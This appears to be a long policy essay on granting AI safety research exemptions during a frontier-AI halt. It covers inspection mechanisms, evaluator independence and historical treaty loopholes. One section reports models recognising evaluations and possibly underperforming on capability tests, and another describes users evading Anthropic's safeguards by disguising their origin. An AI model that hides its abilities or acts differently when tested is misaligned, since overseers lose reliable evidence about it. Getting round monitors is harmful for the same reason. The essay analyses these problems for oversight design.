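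A regulator could reasonably require all level 4 models to stay on monitored computers during a halt, since a developer can't recall a copy. This requirement would be stricter than the proposal.

Some organisations already use or plan to use parts of this approach. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online but gives copies of the model only to academic and other non-commercial users. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans to vary access to the data and AI tools in its pandemic preparedness platform according to how easily someone could misuse them. Pannu, Bloomfield and their colleagues propose tiered access to training data, which would keep most biological data open and restrict only the small part that would substantially help an attacker.

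Anthropic's cases show how determined users get around such rules. The company blocks customers in some countries, but a platform serving dozens of researchers there disguised where their requests came from. Its operator regained access within days of a ban, and when Claude refused a request, sent it to a competitor's model. The safeguards did some good in another case, where a researcher got less help because the stronger models blocked the work and he or she had to use Anthropic's weakest ones. Anthropic concludes that filters can't reliably separate good uses from bad ones in advanced biology, and that only vetted users should have access to models' strongest biological abilities. Vetting would work better if every developer had to do it, which a halt could require.

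### Who would settle a dispute?

Suppose a public health agency wants to predict which changes would let a circulating virus escape existing vaccines. The agency needs the prediction to update the vaccines, but security officials object that an attacker could also use it to choose which changes to make.

Carter and Butchello would let the developer or the platform hosting the model decide, and they acknowledge that this depends on good faith. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the US government to review new models, possibly through CAISI, instead of relying on voluntary talks with the companies. The draft treaty's medical exemptions concern training, so they wouldn't determine who may ask an existing model a particular question.

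A halt would need a panel to decide these cases, with members who understand vaccines and members who understand weapons. The developer could refuse a risky request but shouldn't be able to approve one alone, since it may want the customer's business. The panel could also look for a compromise, such as having a small team run the predictions on a secure computer and give the manufacturer only the new vaccine design, without the list of dangerous changes.

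The panel would have to work quickly during an outbreak, when vaccine developers most need the data that are most dangerous to share. It could grant emergency access for a few weeks and review each case afterwards.

### Can defence keep up?

MIRI's staff think that biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works and can choose one that the latest vaccine doesn't cover, whereas defenders have to protect whole populations. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) agree that AI helps attackers faster than defenders, because better software spreads at once but people have to build and install physical defences.

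Even so, they consider the problem very solvable and recommend several layers of defence: delaying attackers, detecting outbreaks, withstanding them and combating the disease. Guerra (2026) also argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that there is still time to build a layered defence before AI-enabled weapons become a proven danger. Layers are appealing because none has to be very good. If each of four layers independently stopped 30% of attacks, only 24% would get through all four.

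The layers may not be independent, though. Carter and Butchello group evading DNA screening and evading outbreak monitoring under a single type of misuse. If every attack that got past screening also got past monitoring, monitoring would stop none of the remaining attacks, and 34% would get through. Filters and protective equipment avoid this weakness because they can stop a pathogen without identifying it.

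If Scharfman and Strahle are right, the defences that would do most to close the gap depend least on frontier AI. Governments could start building them before a halt, without waiting for anyone to agree on exemptions. An exemption for vaccine research would still help, but mainly with vaccines that someone is ready to test and manufacture.

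## How could an exempted project be checked?

Nobody can observe a small fall in the probability of a catastrophe. On the central estimate, the fictional interpretability project lowers total risk by 0.015 percentage points. If existing models add 1.75 percentage points of risk over the seven remaining years of the halt, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in those years is 98.25% without the project and 98.265% with it. Suppose officials start out thinking it equally likely that the project had this effect or no effect. After seven years without a catastrophe, they should be 50.004% confident that it worked.

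Inspectors have to check things they can observe, such as whether the laboratory did the work it declared, whether the work made AI generally more capable, and whether the useful results reached the people who need them. A project could pass all of these checks and still raise total risk, for instance because its safety method failed on larger models. Inspection can enforce the terms of an exemption, but officials still have to rely on the forecast that led them to grant it.

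*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 mechanisms that inspectors could use. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how AI chips are being used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher, who helped draft the treaty to prevent superintelligence, is mainly concerned with verifying a ban. But an exempt laboratory's work would resemble banned research, so the laboratory would need much the same monitoring.

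### One project from start to finish

Suppose AI agents carry out most of the interpretability project's experiments and sometimes train small models to test an idea. The table applies eight checks from Scher's catalogue to the project. The last column is a judgement based on his descriptions.

| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss | Ready for use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering the plan | Banned work that someone would start by mistake | Unforeseen spillover and deliberate lies | Yes |
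| Approving training techniques | New methods in runs on monitored chips | Methods that someone tries on other chips | Partly |
| Monitoring chips and model use | Undeclared training, or agents working on banned questions | Disguised work and unmonitored chips | Not to a standard that rivals would trust |
| Automated code review | Code that departs from the plan | Code that the laboratory keeps out of the review | Partly |
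| Resident auditors | Undeclared projects and missing records | Much of what the agents do | Yes, with enough expert staff |
| Staff attestations | Violations that honest employees know about | A small group that keeps its secret | Yes |
| Testing models for capability gains | Large, unexplained improvements | Small gains, and ideas that no model uses yet | Only as a reason to investigate |
| Review before publication | Findings that would help others build stronger AI | What staff remember or pass on privately | Yes |

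The laboratory first registers a plan that names the model, computing power, staff and methods. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations, but it also makes excuses harder, because if inspectors later find banned work, either they approved it by mistake or the laboratory avoided the process. Ethics boards already review studies on people before they begin, as drug regulators do for clinical trials. Automation could make reviewing AI projects much faster.

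However, a plan is poor evidence about spillover because the later effects of research are hard to predict. An official reading a 2017 proposal to train AI on human feedback would have had little reason to expect ChatGPT. The plan is more useful as a record for inspectors to compare with what the laboratory does next.

Officials then approve the training techniques. Under the draft treaty, they would use a list. Scher adds a review of the code for training runs on monitored chips, to look for undeclared methods. He is concerned about a secret project that develops a method on a few hidden chips and then needs a large data centre to apply it. The same review would help with an exempt laboratory. If the interpretability project revealed a better way to train AI, the laboratory could not use it on a large monitored cluster without inspectors seeing the code.

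Once the work begins, inspectors can monitor the chips and the model separately. A chip's power draw and memory use may show whether it is training a model or running one. These measurements are unlikely to show whether a short training run is an alignment experiment or a capability experiment, since both can use the same routine. To find out, inspectors would need to run automated classifiers on the AI agents' instructions, tool use and output.

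Developers already use classifiers to detect other kinds of misuse, and Scher thinks they could extend them to banned AI research without much difficulty. Proving to outsiders that they run the classifiers on everything would be much harder. Agents or their users could also disguise a banned task as a permitted one.

An AI system could also review the laboratory's code and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would not have to see trade secrets. The inspectors would need to confirm that the system had read every change and that nobody had tricked it into approving banned work. Because alignment research is supposed to produce new methods, the system would have to compare the code with the registered plan rather than look only for novel training algorithms.

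An exempt laboratory could have resident auditors, who could notice things that the code and logs don't record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. A few auditors could not read everything the agents produce, but they could choose which records to examine closely or ask why a team had stopped keeping notes.

Scher also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no banned research is under way or planned. American law similarly makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Such statements are easy to collect, but an employee in another division might sign a false one in good faith because they know nothing about the project.

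Whistleblowers are also useful, and Scher considers them one of the best ways to find secret projects. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. But when AI agents do most of the research, fewer people know enough to report a violation.

Near the end of the project, inspectors test the laboratory's models for capability gains. They should test all of them, because interpretability research does not change the model it studies and any gain may appear in a different one. Small gains are hard to detect. If a model scores about 70% on two tests of 500 different questions each, the difference between the scores has a margin of error of almost 6 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 16,000 questions per test, though fewer would be needed if both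 tests used the same questions.

Even a clear gain in a model's abilities might have an innocent explanation. Researchers can't yet reliably predict how changes in data, methods and computing power will affect those abilities, so inspectors can't easily tell which gains are unexplained. Scher would treat a gain as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of a violation.

Finally, officials review the findings before publication. American law has precedents for this. It classifies information about nuclear weapon design by default and lets the government block publication of sensitive patent applications. This may be the most important check for interpretability research, because most of its spillover comes through what people learn.

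But a safety method that officials keep secret does not make other developers' models safer. None of the 28 mechanisms checks whether useful results reach the people who need them, presumably because Scher is concerned with enforcing a ban. Officials could send the results confidentially to the developers still running frontier models, then ask a few months later which had used the method. The laboratory should get no credit for reducing risk until someone uses it.

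### How much research can people do on a few chips?

Monitoring depends on knowing where the chips are, but people can do a surprising amount of capability research with very few of them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pre-training innovations used in two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. During pre-training, a model learns from a very large quantity of text. He estimated the computing power used to develop each innovation from the paper that introduced it.

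About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, and about half with no more total computation than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Nine used a negligible amount of computation, although some of those needed many chips for a short time. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. That is 1/250 of what the draft treaty would let anyone use in a training run without approval.

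Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities, twice the number in Barnett's example. A lower limit would be hard to enforce, since Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight in the world.

A tight limit on an exempt laboratory's computation would not prevent capability research while still allowing alignment research. Chen and colleagues' alignment agents used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in their training runs, and about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed less than a third of that. A computing budget large enough for this alignment work would therefore also allow many advances in capability.

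Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier research an innovation built on, and much of the work of showing that an idea still helps in a large model. He also had no data on methods companies keep secret. These omissions make innovation seem to have needed less computing power than it did. But researchers working under a limit would probably waste less and look for ideas that need fewer chips.

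Among innovations that took a significant amount of computation to develop, the amount used has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If hardware needs also keep growing as they have, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and limits on chips will slow research more than they do now. But that trend might not continue during a halt.

Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers who get a good result on eight chips need more chips to find out whether it matters. Inspectors can detect these larger experiments more easily. A halt may not be able to stop people from discovering a better training method, but it has a reasonable chance of stopping them from using it to build a frontier model, provided that nobody has a large secret data centre. Scher considers such data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems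 can do the research without human experts.

### What if the model recognises the test?

Inspectors also need models to behave normally during tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a March 2026 case in which Claude Opus 4.6, during a web research test, guessed which benchmark it was taking. Its successor, Opus 4.7, mentioned the possibility of a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation.

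The true rate of recognition may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which frontier models, when asked, told tests from real use much more often than chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

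Models that recognise a test do not always behave differently. Both papers cite work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's statements about being in a test had little effect on what it did. But the danger is real enough to affect how officials judge a safety method. Models that OpenAI trained not to scheme took fewer covert actions but also became more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test, in which case it would disappear in ordinary use.

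A model can do worse on a capability test than it is able to. Companies normally work hard to get high scores, but a laboratory that will lose its exemption if its models have improved has reason to put in less effort, even if it never tells a model to fail. Inspectors should therefore run the tests themselves and give the model some extra training to bring out hidden abilities. Even then, Scher warns, nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

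Inspectors could at least choose tests that models have trouble recognising as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models recognise many existing tests. Inspectors with access to a model's internals could also adjust its internal activity during a test, which is impossible if they can only send it questions, as a customer does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers did this, and the model then behaved as it did with real users.

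### Who should judge?

The developer knows the most about the project but also has the most to gain from approving it. Anthropic's risk reports show how this conflict of interest can affect a company's judgement even when the company is unusually open. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Among other problems, it criticised the sample size and framing of a survey about how people used the model.

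In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The public statement was defensible, but readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to two. METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A laboratory that judged its own exemption would face the same temptation to leave out how close a result was.

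METR could reach these conclusions because Anthropic let it see the private report and other internal information. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the November assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. They saw the test scores of internal models, the computing power used for each kind of training, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. In October, Anthropic also gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company provided six people with equipment and workspace but can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

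Even after eleven weeks of inside access, METR would not have been surprised to learn that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3, or by as much as three. The estimate that included other companies' models was lower, either because Anthropic's earlier figures had been too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than the others. If METR couldn't measure a whole company's progress more precisely than this, inspectors are unlikely to detect the contribution of one exempt project.

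Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the key evidence. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR says that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another team might have reached a different conclusion.

The British Parliament hasn't seen the evidence either. In late November, the chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish operations, refused on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential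 copy by 11 December.

Under a halt, a regulator could avoid this dispute by appointing a second team, with the same access as the first, to check the reasoning without publishing any secrets. This would not satisfy everyone, but people would no longer have to rely on a single group.

The evaluator's independence also matters. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Donations fund METR, so it depends less on the companies than a commercial evaluator whose customers could refuse to rehire it.

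SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, still considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have the power of the state behind them.

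A national regulator could also have that power, but only if the law provides it. Britain's AI Security Institute has plenty of expertise, yet Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing in September 2026, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants the US Congress to see METR's full report and supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

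Carlsmith favours making it illegal for a company to take a dangerous step until a neutral third party has certified that it meets clear safety standards. He points out that America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, so the power to approve AI projects doesn't have to include control of the AI. A regulator could still become too friendly with the companies it oversees, but it has the best combination of access and authority of the possible judges. It could employ evaluators such as METR and decide for itself what they may publish.

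Other countries would have little reason to trust a national body's decisions. American officials might approve a project as alignment research while Chinese officials suspected it was capability work, or the reverse. An international body would avoid this problem, but Carlsmith warns that any methods it saw while judging a project could leak to rival states' hidden projects and speed up AI development.

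A review could do enough damage to outweigh the benefit of the project under review. The central estimate for the interpretability project includes a 50% chance that its findings help someone build more capable AI. If an international review made that certain, the risk from capability spillover would double from 0.015 to 0.030 points. Together with the direct risk of 0.010 points, this would cancel the expected reduction of 0.040 points.

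Governments could share all their methods, but the leading country would have to give up its advantage, and Carlsmith doubts that its security officials would accept this. Governments could instead refuse all projects and lose the research. Or one country could impose the halt on the others and approve its own projects, which would keep its secrets safer but concentrate a dangerous amount of power. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted evaluation might help. One version is Scher's automated code review, which an international body could use to check whether a project complied without learning how the project worked. Each government would first have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the reviewing system.

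For now, the international body could approve projects that rely only on published methods and downloadable models, because such projects have few secrets to leak. National regulators could judge the rest, subject to international inspection at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to demand such inspections at any facility, and the host country can't refuse. But no member has ever used this right, which suggests that governments may find it politically difficult to accuse each other.

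### What would checking cost?

Scher names four ways people could abuse these mechanisms or cause harm with them: political repression, excessive surveillance, suppression of legitimate research, and leaks. These risks vary greatly by mechanism. A confidential phone line for whistleblowers threatens almost nobody, but software that records everything a researcher does could help a government silence its critics.

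Even honest officials would make many mistakes if they monitored everyone with relevant skills. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people could help advance frontier AI. Suppose a government monitors 30,000 researchers, 30 of whom are breaking the rules. Software that flags 90% of violators and 1% of everyone else would flag 27 violators and about 300 innocent people. More than nine in ten investigations would concern someone who had done nothing wrong, and some researchers would probably leave the field to avoid being investigated. Polygraph tests would not solve this problem. The CIA requires them for all its staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

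Enforcing the halt would require most of this surveillance even without exemptions. Carlsmith finds the prospect alarming, and thinks the monitoring needed to be highly confident that nobody was doing secret algorithm research would be much scarier than monitoring chips. Checking an exempt project is less troubling because it covers only laboratories that have applied, and officials can make close monitoring a condition of approval. A laboratory's staff may have less choice about being monitored than its managers do, so the rules should at least limit monitoring to work devices and work time.

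Slow checks harm legitimate research, as do wrong ones. In the interpretability example, the expected benefit of 0.040 points arrives evenly over seven years. A six-month wait for approval would lose about 0.003 points, or a fifth of the project's net benefit. The same delay could eliminate the net benefit of a project that only just passes. Officials could reduce the delay by approving low-risk parts, such as work on old models, while still examining the rest.

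Each evaluator is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes no sensitive information was lost, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An evaluator with access to several exempt laboratories would be a more attractive target than any one of them.

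Inspectors can limit what thieves could steal by examining sensitive material on the laboratory's own computers and taking away only their conclusions. They can also focus on the AI agents, since Scher expects monitoring AI systems to raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. If agents do most of the interpretability project's work, the laboratory could keep a complete record of the agents' instructions and output for inspectors without recording employees' private conversations.

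## Do exemptions of this kind become loopholes?

Inspectors can hold a laboratory to the terms of its exemption, but if those terms are loose, the laboratory can continue capability work without breaking them. Some exemptions that governments wrote into past bans shrank until nobody needed them, while others grew or served as cover for the activity the ban was meant to stop.

### Whaling for science

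Members of the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. However, Article VIII of the whaling convention lets any member government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and decide how many they may kill. The Commission's Scientific Committee comments on proposed permits but can't refuse them, and the permit holder may sell the meat.

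Japan withdrew its objection to the ban on commercial whaling in 1986 and began a research whaling programme in the Antarctic the following season. The International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* lists the number of whales caught.

| Antarctic season | Whales killed by Japan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1986/87 | 1,941 | Commercial |
| 1987/88 | 273 | Research |
| 1995/96 | 440 | Research |
| 2004/05 | 441 | Research |
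| 2005/06 | 866 | Research |
| 2008/09 | 681 | Research |

Japan's research catch started at about a seventh of the last commercial catch and had tripled by 2005/06, when Japan launched a second, larger programme called JARPA II. Japan also killed 377 whales for research in the North Pacific in 2005, up from 21 in 1994.

The programmes did produce research. The Institute of Cetacean Research's *Scientific contribution from JARPA/JARPAII/NEWREP-A* (2017) lists 73 papers and documents for 1989 to 1995 alone, 34 of them in peer-reviewed journals, including an article called *The Case for Scientific Whaling*. A regulator who counted only publications would probably have renewed the permits.

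Australia took Japan to court over JARPA II in 2010. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) explains how the judges decided, by twelve votes to four, that the programme was not "for purposes of" research, although they accepted that it broadly involved research. They asked whether the programme's design and scale were reasonable for its stated aims, and found several problems:

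- Japan had doubled its target for minke whales to about 850 a year, although the new programme's aims overlapped considerably with the old one's.
- It had started before the Scientific Committee finished reviewing the old programme.
- It had not studied whether researchers could kill fewer whales and use other methods more.
- It caught far fewer whales than planned, including only 103 minke whales in 2012/13, but never changed its aims or targets.
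- It could point to only two peer-reviewed papers after killing about 3,600 minke whales, and neither addressed the programme's aims.

The Court accepted that governments often have several motives, and it didn't try to discover what Japanese officials privately wanted. It held that the research aims alone must justify the number of whales killed, so a government may not kill extra whales to pay for the research.

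This makes a purpose test harder to abuse. Officials could ask an AI laboratory why its safety question needs the amount of computing power it has requested, and refuse any that the laboratory would really use to earn revenue. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* objected to this approach, arguing that reviewing the design of a research programme was a job for the Scientific Committee. That would be a good arrangement if the committee could refuse permits.

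The ruling also came late, in the programme's ninth season, and it did not end research whaling. The Fisheries Agency of Japan pointed out in *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice* that the Court had not ruled out killing whales for research and had expected Japan to consider future permits. Japan began a new Antarctic programme in 2015 with a target of 333 minke whales a year. That October it excluded disputes over marine living resources from the Court's jurisdiction. In 2019 it left the Commission and resumed openly commercial whaling in its own waters.

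### A pesticide with two exemptions

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills pests in soil and stored goods but also destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, with exemptions for "critical" uses. A country applying for an exemption had to request a stated number of tonnes and show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that growers had no feasible substitute. It also had to minimise its use, draw on existing stocks and fund research into alternatives. Each year a committee of experts reviewed the applications, and then the treaty's members voted on them.

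The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) records the result for developed countries.

| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,867 |
| 2015 | 412 | 412 |
| 2020 | 34 | 34 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

Approvals of methyl bromide under the exemption fell by an average of about 31% a year between 2005 and 2015, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms that no country applied in 2026. In 2005, the Pesticide Action Network's *Methyl Bromide Loophole for U.S. Prolongs Ozone Hole* called the exemption a loophole, which was a reasonable worry when members had just approved 16,050 tonnes.

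Most of this decline came from countries asking for less, since members approved between 80% and 96% of the total requested each year from 2005 to 2013. EPA's *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* attributes the drop in American requests partly to alternatives reaching the market. Having to justify each request again the next year presumably encouraged growers to try these alternatives.

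The figures also make the decline look faster than it was, because users could draw on old stocks. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004 and 9,974 tonnes a year later. An AI regulator would face a similar problem if a developer prepared large quantities of training data before a halt.

The last applicant, a strawberry nursery in Canada, asked for the same 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2021, and members approved nearly all of it. Annual review did not reduce the amount because the provincial government, worried about groundwater, would not allow the main substitute, chloropicrin. The nursery's methyl bromide mixture already contained chloropicrin, and a survey had found none in the groundwater.

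The treaty has a second, much looser exemption for the same gas. Countries may use any amount to kill pests in quarantine or before shipping goods, without applying for permission. The Ozone Secretariat (2024) reports that this use stayed near 10,000 tonnes a year for more than two decades, although substitutes could replace 30% to 40% of it. Use was still about 8,000 tonnes in 2024. NAPPO, North America's plant protection organisation, notes that agricultural trade grew over the period, so countries may have used less gas per shipment.

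Some use also moved from the strict critical-use exemption to the loose quarantine exemption. The United States is the only country that classes the treatment of nursery soil as a quarantine use. This treatment accounted for up to 1,476 tonnes in 2009, equal to about a third of what the country received for critical uses that year. Other countries had to phase out the same treatment.

### Risky virus research

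In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread through the air between mammals. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

The pause stopped 21 projects. When it ended in December 2017, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded them, said that ten had received exceptions. Five of these were for work on influenza and five for work on MERS. Much of the MERS work involved adapting the virus to infect mice, so that scientists could test vaccines and treatments on them. MERS was killing about a third of the people known to have it, and the experiments had an obvious medical use, so the release of nearly half of the paused projects does not by itself show that the exemption was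 a loophole.

A more worrying case involved research that never needed an exemption. In 2016 the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, argued that its planned experiments with hybrid bat coronaviruses fell outside the pause. NIH agreed, but required EcoHealth to stop and report if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported such a result, which EcoHealth disputed. A stopping rule is a good idea, but weak if the people who want to continue also take the measurements and decide when to report them.

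After 2017, a government panel reviewed the riskiest proposals before funding. Agencies decided which proposals to send it, and it received only a handful in its first five years.

President Trump ordered a new suspension in May 2025, and agencies had to report exceptions to the White House science office for review. By July, NIH had identified more than 40 projects that might be covered, including some on tuberculosis. Officials were supposed to write a replacement policy within 120 days but missed the September deadline, which left researchers under a temporary rule for longer than intended.

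### India's peaceful nuclear explosion

In the 1960s many governments expected nuclear explosions to be useful for digging canals and extracting gas. The United States carried out 27 such tests between 1961 and 1973, and the Soviet Union carried out more than 120 explosions by 1988. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised to share the benefits of peaceful explosions. But because the same devices could be used as weapons, Article II bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. Under Article V, only the nuclear powers would supply and set off the peaceful ones.

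India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1956 it had promised to use a reactor from Canada only for peaceful purposes, and it had heavy water from the United States on similar terms. Canada's prime minister warned in 1971 that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian supplies to develop an explosive. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device made with plutonium from the reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientists, admitted in 1997 that "the test was not all that peaceful". India tested more devices in 1998, this time openly as weapons.

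Canada had not defined "peaceful", and India used its own definition. After the test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and a group of supplier countries agreed on stricter export rules that prohibited explosives of any kind. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, would ban every nuclear explosion.

The same reasoning applies to training a new frontier model for safety research. The model would have the same capabilities whatever the reason for training it, and the developer would still have it after the research ended. Allowing the use of existing models is safer because it does not create a new one.

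### Why some exemptions shrank

| Exemption | Who approved | Cap on the total | Expiry | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific whaling | The whalers' own government | None | Annual permits, but no end to the programme | Other research methods, for some data | Grew, then shrank after a court ruling |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | All treaty members, after expert review | Tonnes per country | Every year | For most uses | Shrank to nothing |
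| Methyl bromide, quarantine | Each government | None | None | For 30–40% | Fell slowly from a high level |
| Virus research, 2014–17 | The funding agency | None | When the pause ended | Few for some vaccine work | Ten of 21 projects resumed |
| India's reactor | India, in practice | None on explosions | None | Conventional explosives, for smaller jobs | A nuclear test |

Methyl bromide gives the best comparison because both exemptions cover the same chemical under the same treaty, but they serve different needs. Importing countries often require fumigation, so an exporter can't simply choose a substitute, and the Panel expects some quarantine uses to continue for a long time.

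Outside approval is probably the most important safeguard against loopholes. In the whaling and Indian cases, the government that wanted the activity also decided whether the exemption covered it. A cap matters too, because it makes applicants compete with one another and makes growth in exempted activity visible. The strawberry nursery case shows that expiry dates achieve little if applicants have no alternative.

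A country can also reduce an exempt use without a treaty. New Zealand cut its quarantine use of methyl bromide from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024. Stricter air-quality limits doubled the cost of treatment, which made alternatives such as stripping the bark from logs more competitive. However, some of the fumigation moved to India.

Alignment researchers have some substitutes for frontier models, including older models, small models and theory, so a regulator could borrow the critical-use criteria. A laboratory would have to show that an older model could not answer its question, that it had asked for as little computing power as possible, and that nobody had already published the result. It would also have to explain how it planned to stop needing a frontier model.

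### What a developer gains from an exemption

A company with an exemption can keep its researchers, chips and best models in use during a halt, while a competitor without one may have to let staff go and give up its data centres. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre would take twelve. A company that kept its chips could therefore restart months before a competitor that had to rebuild.

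Four months is a long time in this industry. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, and Scher and colleagues think that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Governments would therefore also want exemptions for their own developers.

An exemption lets a company keep its people and equipment together. This is partly desirable, since safety research needs both, but it makes the exemption valuable to the company even if the research fails. The company might apply for projects it does not care about to avoid closing its laboratory.

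It would also be tempted to do some capability work. Suppose this work is worth *G* to the company, and that inspectors detect it with probability *d*, in which case the company loses the gain and pays a fine *F*. Cheating pays unless

*F* > *G*(1 − *d*) / *d*.

With a 20% chance of detection, the fine has to be more than four times the gain, *G*. Few governments would impose a fine that large on a leading company, and inspectors would struggle to detect small amounts of capability work. Reducing *G* may be easier. For example, officials could bar the company from using methods or models from exempt work in its products for two years after the halt. They could also place the research in a separate organisation that sells nothing.

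The end of a halt also creates incentives. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for relaxing the limits, whatever the condition was intended to achieve. If the halt ends on a fixed date and they expect no extension, they can spend the preceding months preparing to expand. He would still begin with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development can safely resume. An exempt laboratory would be well placed to influence that organisation, because it would produce much of the evidence.

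### What companies have done with their own safety promises

OpenAI promised in July 2023 to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on Superalignment, a new team that would work on controlling superintelligent AI. The team broke up in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team had never received its 20%. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research teams. This change may have been sensible, but it made the promise impossible for outsiders to check.

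Anthropic pointed to less careful competitors when it weakened its commitment to pause in February 2026. In 2023, it had made a related argument for building frontier models in *Core Views on AI Safety*. It reasoned that some safety problems might appear only in very capable systems, so careful researchers needed to work close to the frontier. It also acknowledged the risk that safety research would speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

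Google gave a different justification in February 2025, when it dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security.

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is the case most relevant to such an exemption. OpenAI says that most of the reinforcement learning on Astra around that time was for testing safeguards. This is plausible, since a developer has to train a model to find out whether a new safeguard survives training. But if it is true, a rule that exempted safety testing would have exempted most of that training, even though Astra was a frontier model.

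None of these cases proves that a company was insincere. The companies faced new competitors and learned more about their models, and a promise made in 2023 might well have been wrong by 2026. But each company could change its own promise. Under a halt, a developer should need someone else's permission to change the terms of its exemption.

### Signs of drift

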